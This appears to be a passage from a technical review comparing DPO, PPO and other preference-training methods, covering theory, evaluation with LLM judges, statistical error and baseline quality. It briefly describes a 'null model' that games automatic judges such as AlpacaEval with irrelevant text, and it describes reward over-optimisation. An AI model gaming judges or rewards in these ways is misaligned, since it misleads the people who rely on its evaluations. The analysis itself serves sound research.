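The DPO term starts larger but shrinks faster as the number of preference pairs, $n$, grows. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at $n=d/\beta^2$, or 100,000 pairs for 1,000 features and β = 0.1. The bounds therefore favour the reward-based method on small datasets and DPO on large ones, but they only limit how badly each method can do, so the method with the lower bound may not be the better one. When the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the reward-based method also has an approximation error that more data does not remove. DPO has an additional bias from the distance between the KL-penalised optimum and the ideal policy.

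Shi and colleagues prove a sharper separation, in which both models have the same number of parameters and neither is misspecified. Responses are two tokens long, and the part of the reward that comes from the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy cannot, because its parameters for the first token must also account for what may follow, and that involves nearly all the features. The squared error in the learned reward is then of order

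$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model},\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}$$

Shi and colleagues cite a finding that effective reward models use 4% to 8% of their features. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=50$, $k\log d$ is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many pairs, again leaving out constants.

Even this result depends on an estimator that searches directly for the best set of $k$ features, which is usually impractical when there are many features. For an efficient alternative, the paper proves only an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is weaker than the guarantee for DPO once $n$ exceeds about $d^2/(k\log d)$. Developers use neither estimator to train reward models. The proof shows that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy of the same size, but not how often this happens in practice.

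Their experiment with ordinary training agrees with the proof. With 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, a GPT-2 reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and its lead grew as the data shrank. In summarisation, however, Swamy and colleagues found that the lead of online training stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data. Their hypothesis implies that the lead should vanish with unlimited data, but they suspect that all available datasets are far too small to show this.

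### Predictions that experiments can test

Most of these theories predict that DPO can do worse than reward-based fine-tuning, but they disagree about what would help it catch up. The table lists the predictions that differ most usefully, with a result that would count against each.

| Change in the experiment | Prediction | Result that would count against it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove some kinds of response from the preference data | DPO suffers more than PPO | Both suffer equally | Xu and colleagues; Song and colleagues |
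| Add a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, without a reward model | DPO recovers much of the lost ground | The gap stays as it was | Song and colleagues |
| Limit the policy but keep an accurate reward model | The reward-based method wins, and online DPO need not catch up | DPO matches it | Shi and colleagues |
| Weaken the reward model but keep a capable policy | DPO wins | The reward-based method still wins | Shi and colleagues |
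| Change which responses the dataset compares, with the same underlying preferences | DPO's policy changes and may fall below the reference model | DPO's results stay stable | Gopalan and colleagues |
| Choose a task in which judging is as hard as writing | Online training with a reward model loses its advantage | The advantage persists | Swamy and colleagues |
| Choose a task that needs longer planning | The advantage of online training grows | It stays the same or shrinks | Swamy and colleagues |
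| Add many more preference pairs | The reward model's advantage shrinks | It stays constant or grows, even on very large datasets | Shi and colleagues; Swamy and colleagues |

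## How gains are measured and what the measures miss

The results of testing these predictions can depend on how researchers score responses. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post whose writer also co-wrote *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, reports private claims from industry that PPO beats DPO by well over 5% on average. It adds that the people making these claims don't say which tests they averaged.

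### Reward models, judges, tests and people

Scoring responses with a held-out reward model is the fastest way to measure gains. The model scores a response in a single pass, so researchers can follow a training run step by step. It must be separate from the reward model used in training, because PPO raises the scores that model gives whether or not the responses improve. The same applies to iterative DPO when a reward model labels its pairs. Even a separate reward model may make the same errors as the one used in training if both learned from the same preference data.

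For chat models, researchers usually ask a strong language model to judge. Four such tests recur in comparisons of DPO and PPO:

- MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. A GPT-4 judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced it.
- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fairly simple instructions. GPT-4 Turbo writes the opposing answers and also acts as the judge, giving the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate.
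- Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 harder prompts, which an automated pipeline selected from 200,000 real user queries. The judge compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4, once in each order. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*.
- In TL;DR summarisation, the model summarises Reddit posts and the judge compares its summaries with human-written ones.

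Tests that rely on a judge can detect broad changes in helpfulness, clarity and style, which no simple program can check, but they can't reliably distinguish a better answer from one that merely appeals to the judge.

Exact-match tests and unit tests give no credit for a longer or friendlier answer. GSM8K checks the final answers to grade-school maths problems, and HumanEval runs unit tests on Python functions that the model writes. But these tests detect only changes in correctness, which are often a small part of what preference training changes. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues point out that users strongly prefer chat-tuned models to their base models, even though the two get similar scores on traditional knowledge benchmarks.

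Human ratings are the most direct measure of what preference training aims to improve. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. A new model may need weeks or months to collect enough votes, so the Arena is impractical for the dozens of training runs in a typical comparison. Visitors may also choose a response for its surface features and overlook factual errors. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) therefore call the Arena a "silver standard" in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

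Several of these tests are still in use in 2026, although their judges and the models they use for comparison are old. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) evaluate chat models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, use GPT-4o to judge TL;DR summaries, and add tests of mathematical reasoning. MT-Bench is less useful for close comparisons. Among 20 leading models, Li and colleagues found that it gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 22.6% of pairs, against 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for Arena-Hard. However, Arena-Hard is their own benchmark, and the 20 models differed more than two fine-tuned versions of the same model usually do.

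### Length and style

Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers. People do too, but a model can exploit a judge's preference further than theirs. Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by changing only the instructions about length. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. Equal answers would win 50% of the time, so a model can gain about 14 points without any new ability.

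Preference data often favours longer responses, and training can amplify this tendency. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that the responses of DPO-trained models keep getting longer during training, even after the win rate has stopped improving.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. For each tested model, it fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

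$$P(\text{model wins on }x)=\sigma\Big(a+b\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+c\,g_x\Big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the opponent's, $s$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta$, and $g_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ describe the tested model. The corrected win rate leaves out the middle term and averages the rest over all prompts. If $a=-0.5$, $b=0.8$, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the predicted win rate without the prompt term is 53% before the correction and 38% after it.

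With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's results under the different length instructions ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. Some preference-trained models lost much of their apparent lead. A DPO-trained Mistral system that picked the best of 16 samples had led a version of GPT-4 whose answers were less than half as long by 19 points, 34.9% to 15.8%. After the correction, the Mistral system scored 30.0% and the GPT-4 version 30.2%.

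The correction is less reliable when a model's answers are almost always longer than the opponent's, because the regression has to extrapolate to equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this, so some corrected win rates may be wrong. The correction may also remove real quality when the extra length contains useful information. A high corrected score does not mean that a model is concise. Interconnects describes the PPO models from Ivison and colleagues as "extremely yappy", despite their high length-controlled scores.

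Formatting can have a similar effect. An instruction to be more detailed raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama 3.1 70B from 44.5 to 53.5. When Li and colleagues added length and the density of headings, bold text and lists to the regression as controls, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary version 41.7.

### How far to trust a judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure is less impressive than it seems, because agreement between people drops from about 81% to 63% when ties are counted, according to *MindTailor* (2026), which uses their results as a reference point.

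The 2023 paper also found several biases in GPT-4's judgements. When GPT-4 compared two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Judging both orders, as Arena-Hard does, or randomising the order, as AlpacaEval does, largely corrects for this. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. *AMA-Bench* (2026) likewise reports that a judge with reference answers was 92.67% accurate on 300 human-labelled cases, but open-ended chat has no reference answers.

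The size of a gain also depends on the judge, so any report of it needs to say which judge was used. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same systems against GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus finished ahead of Mistral Large with all three judges, but its lead was 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 15.1 with Opus itself and 2.0 with Mistral Large.

Measured gains can also be misleading when similar models label the training data and judge the results. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so a model trained on it may gain on AlpacaEval 2 partly by matching GPT-4's preferences. When DPO and PPO train on the same pairs, this probably inflates both methods' gains over SFT more than it affects the difference between them.

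Studies suggest that judges agree with people most when the criteria are clear and scores are averaged over many responses. Using a yes-or-no rubric, a judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) agreed with people 86.7% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (88.9%). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested looser qualities. The correlation between judges and people on single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, but agreement was substantially better for each model's average.

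Agreement among model judges is weak evidence that they match human judgment. For legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did, yet each correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the human average. The annotators agreed so little on one criterion, comprehensiveness, that their average may be a poor standard. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with a mean correlation of 0.967, so inconsistency among them is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement with the two local models tested as judges.

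In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge passed a test for replacing a human reviewer on human-written answers but failed it on model-written ones. This matters for preference training, where judges assess only model-written text, but the study had few reviewers, so the result is only suggestive. Combining judges may help. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together matched the Arena's rankings better than either did alone, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges tracked human ratings better than one large judge did.

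If a judge picks the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2=56\%$. The gain looks smaller, but the better model still comes out ahead, and more prompts make this clearer. More prompts don't correct a systematic bias, however. If the judge prefers long answers and one method produces more of them, extra prompts make the wrong result look more certain.

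In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed how badly a judge can fail by building a "null model" that answers every prompt with the same irrelevant text. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. Without length control its win rate was 76.9%, and the correction raised it because the text was short. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

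The null model was a deliberate attack, and fixed text containing ordinary self-praise won less than 1% of the time. The attack shows that a model can achieve a high win rate with worthless answers, which is a particular concern when a similar judge also supplied the training signal. It does not suggest that published gains from DPO or PPO are generally fake. Anyone who read a sample of the null model's responses would see the problem immediately.

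### Sampling error, seeds and repeated comparisons

Even a perfect judge would see only a limited number of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a 25% win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75/805}=0.0153$. The interval is therefore about ±3 points, from 22% to 28%. The formula assumes that every prompt is a clear win or loss. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities, so the true interval is somewhat narrower.

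The interval is widest at 50%:

| Test | Prompts | 95% interval at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | ±3.5 points |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| TL;DR, as Gorbatovski and colleagues ran it | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| TL;DR, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran it | 256 | ±6.1 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | ±7.7 points |

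These intervals assume that the prompts are independent. Arena-Hard produces 1,000 judgments per model from only 500 prompts, so they carry less information than 1,000 independent judgments would. Miller found that ignoring such groupings can make the estimated standard error a third of its correct size.

Comparing two models combines the errors in both their scores, but a paired test can reduce the combined error. Suppose one model wins on 25% of 805 prompts and another wins on 29% of the same prompts. If the two results were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be 4 ± 4.3 points, which includes zero. A paired test averages the differences on each prompt. Prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, the interval shrinks to 4 ± 3.1 points and no longer includes zero.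 Pairing needs no extra evaluation, but it does require the results for each prompt, which papers often leave out.

None of this covers the randomness of training. A new random seed changes the order of the data and, for PPO, the responses the policy samples and the starting weights of the critic. If a model's true win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, before any error from the prompts. Averaging three runs of each method reduces this to 1.2 points, but testing one checkpoint on more prompts does not reduce it. A fair test of PPO should also retrain the reward model with each seed, since a reward model that turns out poorly by chance affects every policy trained on it.

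Repeated comparisons can also produce false gains. If 20 new losses are all exactly as good as DPO, and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significantly different is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here widens each confidence interval by about half.

Tuning also inflates scores when researchers choose settings by their benchmark results. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, or at least 24 combinations. If 24 combinations were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 1.5 points, the best would look about 3 points better than it was. The real inflation is smaller because the combinations are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated. A new method with 24 attempts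 still has an advantage over a baseline with one, unless researchers choose settings on one set of prompts and test the chosen settings on another.

### Why the KL divergence matters

A win rate also depends on how far training has moved the policy from the reference model. Suppose DPO reaches a 55% win rate at a KL divergence of 10 and PPO reaches 60% at 25. PPO may be the better method, or it may just have moved the policy further. With a smaller β, DPO might have reached 62% at a KL divergence of 25. Using the same β for both would not make the comparison fair, because the coefficient acts on different losses and the two methods can end at very different distances.

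Researchers can compare the methods more fairly by training each with several values of β, saving checkpoints during training, and plotting quality against KL divergence from the starting model. One method is clearly better if its curve lies above the other's throughout the relevant range. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much change a developer will accept, since a policy far from its starting point may lose variety or earlier skills that the judge does not test. Gorbatovski and colleagues plot such curves as a secondary check.

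Methods with equal KL divergence from the reference policy can still differ in how much they have optimised the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of only $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples, and PPO needed far more KL for a similar improvement. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while small, targeted changes can affect the reward a lot. A comparison at equal KL therefore measures how much quality each method gains for a given divergence. Researchers should also report the best result each method reaches at any KL.

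### Over-optimisation in both families

Quality does not rise indefinitely along these curves. Gao and colleagues showed this for reward models in an artificial setup where a 6-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of them. PPO then optimised the policy against a proxy, while the large model measured the "gold" reward. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward peaked and then fell.

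With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold reward under PPO closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\kappa\log d)$$

where α and κ depend on the reward model and its data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\kappa-1}$. If α = 1 and κ = 0.4, for example, quality peaks at a KL of about 20 and is back at its starting level by about 148. Larger reward models and more data led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given distance and acted much like stopping early, though the result may depend on the PPO settings.

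DPO might avoid the problem because it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a contrastive method whose loss stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using seven values of β for each combination of method and size. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with the dataset's on 256 held-out prompts, at four checkpoints during the single pass through the data and again at the end.

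With DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates rose and then fell as KL from the reference model increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint usually peaked after 25% of the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust and showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO also stayed closer to the reference model for the same β, as its fixed target would suggest. Penalising length changed the curves but did not remove the decline, so longer summaries were not the whole cause. DPO and SLiC showed similar curves on a Gemma 2 model and a dialogue dataset.

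With 256 prompts, a difference of a few points between two checkpoints is weak evidence. The better evidence is that the same hump-shaped curve appears across many settings. Gao's formula fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the data support a hump more than any particular formula.

The effect of model size seems to differ between the two studies. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at about the same KL as a smaller one, while larger policies were more robust in the DPO experiments. This is probably because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so making it larger improves the reward model, which Gao and colleagues found to matter.

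The causes may differ too. PPO can exploit its reward model's errors, while DPO may decline because its loss leaves the probabilities of unseen responses free to change, as in the example of Xu and colleagues. In a toy problem with one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three contrastive methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the amount varied between repeated DPO runs. Neither study compared DPO with PPO on the same data and at the same scale, so they cannot show which family over-optimises more.

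The choice of checkpoint can decide a comparison. If researchers always take DPO's final checkpoint but stop PPO when its responses look best, DPO may lose only because it trained past its peak. This is hard to detect from DPO's training statistics. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the win rate and either the training loss or how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs. A rising proxy reward is equally uninformative for PPO. Both methods need regular checks on freshly generated responses, with the same rule for choosing a checkpoint.

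### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Data: train both methods on the same preference pairs, and report any unlabelled prompts or fresh responses that only one of them uses.
- Starting model: begin from the same SFT checkpoint, and state the size and origin of the reward model.
- Tuning budget: try a similar number of settings for each method, and choose settings and checkpoints on prompts outside the final test.
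- Compute: count reward-model training and response generation as well as policy updates.
- KL: plot quality against KL for several values of β, and give each method's best point.
- Judge: use one that did not label the training data, show it both orders, report response lengths, and add exact-match tests and a sample of human ratings.
- Seeds: repeat the whole of each method's training, including the reward model, at least three times. Report paired intervals and correct for the number of comparisons.

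## What the papers that introduced contrastive methods compared against

The paper that introduced DPO included PPO in all three of its main experiments. The researchers tuned PPO themselves for one task, used a PPO policy of unstated origin for another, and tried a public PPO model for the third but found it too weak to use. Later papers on contrastive methods often compared their methods only with DPO.

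### DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue

In the simplest experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final score, so the true reward was known. The SFT model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. The 22 training runs included four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. The paper plots the true reward against KL divergence, and DPO earned more reward than PPO throughout the range.

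The researchers also gave PPO the classifier itself as its reward, once with a public library's default settings and once with normalised rewards and further tuning. DPO still did better. With the true reward, the best policy for the KL-penalised objective earns at least as much as any other policy at the same KL divergence, so these PPO runs must have fallen short of the optimum. The result is therefore evidence about the optimiser more than about reward models. It also weakens Shi and colleagues' explanation for DPO's win, a poor reward model, because PPO did worse even without a learned reward.

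The second task was TL;DR summarisation. DPO and PPO started from the same public SFT version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where each did best. The paper does not make clear who trained this PPO policy, and it reports no search over PPO's settings. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned β for DPO either. If the two win rates were independent, a 4-point gap would need about 1,160 prompts to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

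DPO's advantage was larger in other conditions. At higher sampling temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to about the level of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither method was trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO beat them 26% of the time. Both results come from the same PPO policy, so they don't show whether a better-tuned one would have had the same weaknesses.

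Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts with 25 volunteers, who preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. If these judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from 52% to 64%. Two people judged most of the comparisons, so the real interval is wider and may reach 50%. When GPT-4 was asked only which summary was better, DPO won 47% of the time against PPO, but it won 54% when GPT-4 was also asked to consider conciseness. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because it produced judgments that agreed better with the volunteers' overall preferences. That is a sensible reason, but DPO's lead is small if changing the prompt's wording can reverse it.

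For dialogue, "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" trained Pythia 2.8B on about 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It also tested a public PPO model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which that model beat the base Pythia model, so it used best-of-128 sampling as a rough proxy for PPO. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO matched or slightly exceeded best-of-128 sampling, and was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the chosen responses in the dataset.

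Best-of-128 is a fairly strong baseline but a poor substitute for PPO. Its KL divergence from the starting model is at most about 3.9, while PPO can move much further and may end up better or worse. The dialogue experiment has no usable PPO result, but it shows that DPO can get the benefit of sampling 128 responses without the computation that sampling requires.

### Contrastive Preference Learning and robot control

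The language-model experiments treat a whole response as one decision. A robot makes many decisions in sequence, and labellers compare short stretches of its behaviour, called segments. The usual approach applies the Bradley-Terry model to the total reward in each segment. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, argue that this describes human choices badly. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal. It moves towards the goal in one segment and away from it in another, but reaches it in neither. Both totals are zero, so the model predicts that people will choose each segment equally often, although most people would prefer the first.

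Their alternative is that people judge by regret, which measures how much an action gives up compared with acting optimally. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state $s$ if the robot acts optimally from then on, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the value if it takes action $a$ first. The regret of the action is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, and its negative is the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$. For a preferred segment $\zeta^+$ and a rejected one $\zeta^-$, the regret model gives

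$$P(\zeta^+\succ\zeta^-)=\sigma\left(\sum_{\zeta^+}A^*(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{\zeta^-}A^*(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

This leaves out discounting, as the main experiments did. If a segment that moves towards the goal has a total regret of 0 and one that moves away has a total regret of 2, the model predicts that people choose the first segment 88% of the time.

The next step uses a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus, weighted by a coefficient $\alpha$, for keeping its behaviour varied. There the optimal policy satisfies $\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, so the advantage of an action is just $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$. Substituting the trainable policy into the preference model gives the loss of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL):

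$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPL}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_{\zeta^+}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{\zeta^-}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

The derivation resembles that of DPO, where the partition function cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. But robot segments may start in and pass through different states, so the corresponding terms would not cancel. The regret model avoids this problem because each advantage already has $V^*(s)$ subtracted from it.

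Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method. If each segment is one action from the same starting state, the advantage is the reward minus $V^*(s)$. This term cancels when two segments are compared, so regret predicts the same choices as reward. Adding a reference model then gives the DPO loss.

Like DPO, CPL can fail to determine the probability of actions that nobody compared. Its practical version therefore multiplies the rejected segment's summed log-probability by a number $\lambda$ below 1. If $\alpha=0.1$, and the chosen and rejected segments have log-probabilities of −20 and −30 in one comparison and −40 and −50 in another, the loss without $\lambda$ is 0.31 for both comparisons. With $\lambda=0.5$, the losses are 0.97 for the first and 1.70 for the second, so training favours policies that make the recorded behaviour more likely.

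The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes per task from mediocre policies and cut them into segments of 64 steps. They used a separate, fully trained policy and its value estimates, rather than human labellers, to calculate each segment's regret. The dense datasets contained comparisons of every pair among 2,500 segments, and the sparse ones contained 10,000 comparisons among 20,000 segments.

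CPL had three main baselines. SFT first imitated all the segments, then only the preferred ones. P-IQL fitted a reward model, then applied Implicit Q-Learning, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, to the recorded data. PPO optimised a learned reward with a KL penalty and also collected 3.84 million new steps in the simulator. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over the six tasks.

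| Input and preference data | SFT | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot state, dense | 51.3 | 56.2 | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| Robot state, sparse | 51.4 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 67.9 |
| Camera images, dense | 53.3 | 61.5 | Not run | 64.5 |
| Camera images, sparse | 53.9 | 64.9 | Not run | 65.4 |

With robot states as input, CPL beat PPO on five of the six tasks with dense data and on four with sparse data, though some of the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. Hejna and colleagues call the comparison unfair because PPO had up to 25 times as much data, counting the new steps it collected, but this advantage for PPO makes CPL's result more impressive. With camera images and sparse comparisons, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well. CPL took 10.2 hours against P-IQL's 16.5 and trained less than a quarter as many parameters.

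Part of CPL's larger lead on dense data may come from P-IQL's tuning. The researchers tuned every method with 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings when they added more. In one scaling test, P-IQL's reward-model loss was near zero with 2 comparisons per segment but about 0.16 with 16, so the reward model was underfitting. Longer training might have fixed this. The researchers present the underfitting as a practical disadvantage of having another model to tune, which is fair, but it does not show that reward-based methods must do worse as comparisons become denser.

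The scores also come from the peak of each learning curve, after averaging over neighbouring checkpoints and then over seeds. The averaging avoids picking one lucky checkpoint, but using the peak assumes that a developer would know when to stop training. This helps methods that overfit quickly, and Hejna and colleagues note that supervised methods such as CPL overfit more easily than P-IQL.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping tasks. On one hopping dataset, CPL scored 109.1 and P-IQL 88.6, but on one walking dataset, CPL scored 48.3 and P-IQL 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the preferences in that walking dataset did not follow the regret model, because a single person had labelled them using rules planned in advance. With so few labels, CPL first had to train a model to predict human choices between whole segments, then use it to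 label many more pairs.

These experiments show that a contrastive loss can compete with reinforcement learning on long sequences of decisions, but they are limited evidence about language models. In the main tests, the labels followed exactly the preference model that CPL assumes, but human choices may not. For ordinary chat data, with two responses to one prompt, the regret and reward models coincide, so CPL's use of regret makes no difference. It could matter for conversations in which the user's next message depends on the model's reply, but Hejna and colleagues knew of no such preference dataset for language models.

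PPO's difficulties may not carry over to language models either. The policies that took robot states as input were small networks choosing continuous movements, and the researchers attribute much of the trouble to long horizons and an unstable KL divergence. Ahmadian and colleagues say a pre-trained language model is an easier starting point. Even for DPO, Hejna and colleagues claim only that such an objective "can work as well as RL" when each episode is a single step.

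### SimPO and ORPO

By 2024, researchers proposing a new contrastive loss could treat DPO as the main method to outperform. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and other offline methods, but not with PPO or any other online reinforcement learning method. Across base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard.

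Both Mistral leads on AlpacaEval 2 exceed the error from sampling 805 prompts. The Llama 3 leads of 3.8 and 4.4 points are about as large as that error or slightly smaller, though a paired test could reduce the error. That error also excludes variation between training seeds. The agreement across all four starting models is better evidence than any single margin.

The tuning was more careful than in most such comparisons, because every method had its own search. The DPO search covered 12 combinations (three values of β and four learning rates), and the SimPO search covered 48 (two values of β, six margins and the same learning rates). If all the settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 1.5 points, choosing the best of 48 instead of the best of 12 would add about 0.9 points. On that estimate, the larger grid explains little of a 6-point lead, though it could account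 for most of the smallest lead. The grid may also have missed SimPO's best settings. Meng and colleagues note that β = 10, far above the values they searched, sometimes worked better for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.

The SimPO paper also reported that SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than DPO. The paper acknowledges that the memory saving disappears if a DPO program runs the reference model separately from the training step, though that was not standard practice.

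RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) compared average log-probabilities before SimPO did. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), RRHF ranks several responses with a reward model and trains the policy to give the better ones a higher average log-probability per token. RRHF needs a reward model but not reinforcement learning, so comparing it with SimPO doesn't show how well PPO would do with that reward model.

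*ORPO* did compare its method with reinforcement learning. Its controlled experiments trained OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on two preference datasets. A 350-million-parameter reward model supplied the reward for PPO, and a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset scored the results. ORPO won at least 65% of comparisons with PPO at every size. Its win rate against DPO on Anthropic's dataset rose from about 42% for the smallest model to 71% for the largest.

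The baselines in the ORPO paper were tuned much less than those in the SimPO paper. Every DPO run used a β of 0.1, and the paper gives one set of PPO settings, apart from different length limits for the two datasets. For the 350-million-parameter model on UltraFeedback, ORPO beat the PPO policy more often than it beat plain SFT, which suggests that PPO was not working properly and may have made its starting model worse. The judge model was also trained on the same preferences as every method it assessed, and its judgments were not checked against human ratings.

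At 7 billion parameters, the ORPO paper compared its models with ones released by other developers. Two versions of Mistral trained with ORPO scored 11.33% and 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2, and 7.23 and 7.32 on MT-Bench. The paper emphasises that they outperformed larger instruction-tuned models. A closer comparison is Zephyr, another Mistral 7B model, which Hugging Face had trained with SFT and then DPO. It scored 10.99% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.34 on MT-Bench. The 95% interval for a single AlpacaEval score at this level is about ±2 points, so these results show no clear difference in quality. ORPO's advantage here was that it needed no separate SFT stage. Later sweeps retested both SimPO and ORPO with more uniform tuning.

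### Why a PPO baseline is easy to get wrong

The PPO failures in these papers are plausible because implementing PPO involves many small choices. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline from scratch with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they list more than 20 details that matter, many of which a paper's method section would normally leave out.

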